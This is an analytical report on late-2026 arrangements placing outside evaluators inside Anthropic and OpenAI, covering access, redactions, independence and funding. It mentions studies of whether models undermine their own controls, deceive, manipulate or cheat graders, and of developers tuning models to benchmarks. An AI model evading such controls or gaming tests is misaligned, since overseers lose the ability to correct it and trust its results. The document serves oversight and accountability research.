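In late 2026, developers began to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this practice. Outsiders used to see a model only shortly before release, but it can do harm inside the company long before then. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which nobody can learn by testing a finished model.

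| Arrangement | Who chose the evaluator | What the evaluator sees | What the developer can keep out of the published report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's earlier review for Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what an employee sees | Confidential information, but not the whole report |
| Four assessors inside OpenAI | OpenAI | What the agreed scope covers | Confidential information; OpenAI can also ask for a delay |

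On 15 October, Anthropic described its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) also reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its first assessment under this arrangement, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

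The access has already revealed a difference between public and private claims that readers couldn't have found themselves. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

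The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for faster AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed that threshold.

The main weakness is that readers still can't see much of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its overall conclusions, say that Anthropic had removed evidence, and say whether a finding depended on it. Those rights are valuable because readers at least know that something is missing. But readers have to trust METR's reading of the evidence, and METR says that much of it had several plausible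 interpretations.

A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. Anthropic wouldn't give it to the committee either. White accepted that withholding the information makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off.

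A developer's formal rights alone are a poor guide to how much it will withhold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August document for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked under older terms that let Anthropic block the whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing. However, the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report, so they had less to reveal. An evaluator with wider access will learn more secrets, so its published report may have more gaps.

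Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. According to Bot Mutiny, the October assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. This gives the staffing concern some support, because the team was small for such a broad question, though it saw far more than any outside evaluator had before.

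Better access also didn't remove the problem of gaming, because even evaluators inside one company can't measure how much its rivals inflate their scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate on an index of benchmark scores. When it included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible explanations. The earlier figures may have understated Anthropic's progress, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

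Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, but there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or report. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture can provide many more people than a nonprofit, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so readers should discount its favourable findings more than METR's until someone else pays for them.

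### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Using several evaluators instead of one discourages leniency, because a lenient evaluator risks embarrassment if another finds what it missed. This works only where their assignments overlap, and OpenAI gave these evaluators different tasks.

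Transluce's task comes closest to what Alonso and Câmara's model recommends. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat the grader. They will therefore check how good the tests are, not just whether OpenAI reports the results correctly.

Apollo Research agreed to send six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their own controls or those of their successors. The agreement lets Apollo tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

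Apollo used that right in early December, when its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* adds that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching any definite finding. The public can't yet tell which side is right. But if Apollo had lacked the right to speak, readers might later have taken a report of no problems as reassurance about all of OpenAI's models.

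In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of credible partners and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do it.

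An evaluator may learn more by studying one training process thoroughly than by examining everything superficially. METR took a broader approach for its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, which allowed a comparison across companies that no single-company pilot can provide. With either approach, a clean finding applies only to the part of the company that the evaluator examined.

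### Outside auditors under the White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI are also parties to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes it as including a more general pledge by companies to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four assessments as a way of keeping that pledge.

Without a shared pledge, the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to invite an evaluator. Once every company that signed is supposed to have an auditor, not having one is a bad sign, like leaving a line blank on a standard reporting form.

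But the accord is voluntary, and companies that hire their own auditors are in the same position as the Gujarat plants under the old system. The lack of standards for evaluators makes this worse, because a company can choose an auditor whose methods suit it, and the auditor has no agreed measure of what counts as a failure.

No public evidence yet shows that any of these arrangements has stopped a release or led to a penalty for a false report. It is too early to know whether developers will invite back an evaluator that embarrasses them. Better detection has limited effect if penalties stay small. Suppose an evaluator inside the company raises the chance of exposing a lie worth $100 million from 5% to 50%. The penalty needed to deter the lie would then fall from $1.9 billion to $100 million, which is still 100 times the maximum fine for a violation under California's law.

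The Gujarat experiment suggests changes developers could make without revealing more secrets to the public. They could pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign the evaluators. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat a random fifth of the first one's checks, read the evidence the developer had removed from the published report, and publish only whether it reached the same conclusions.
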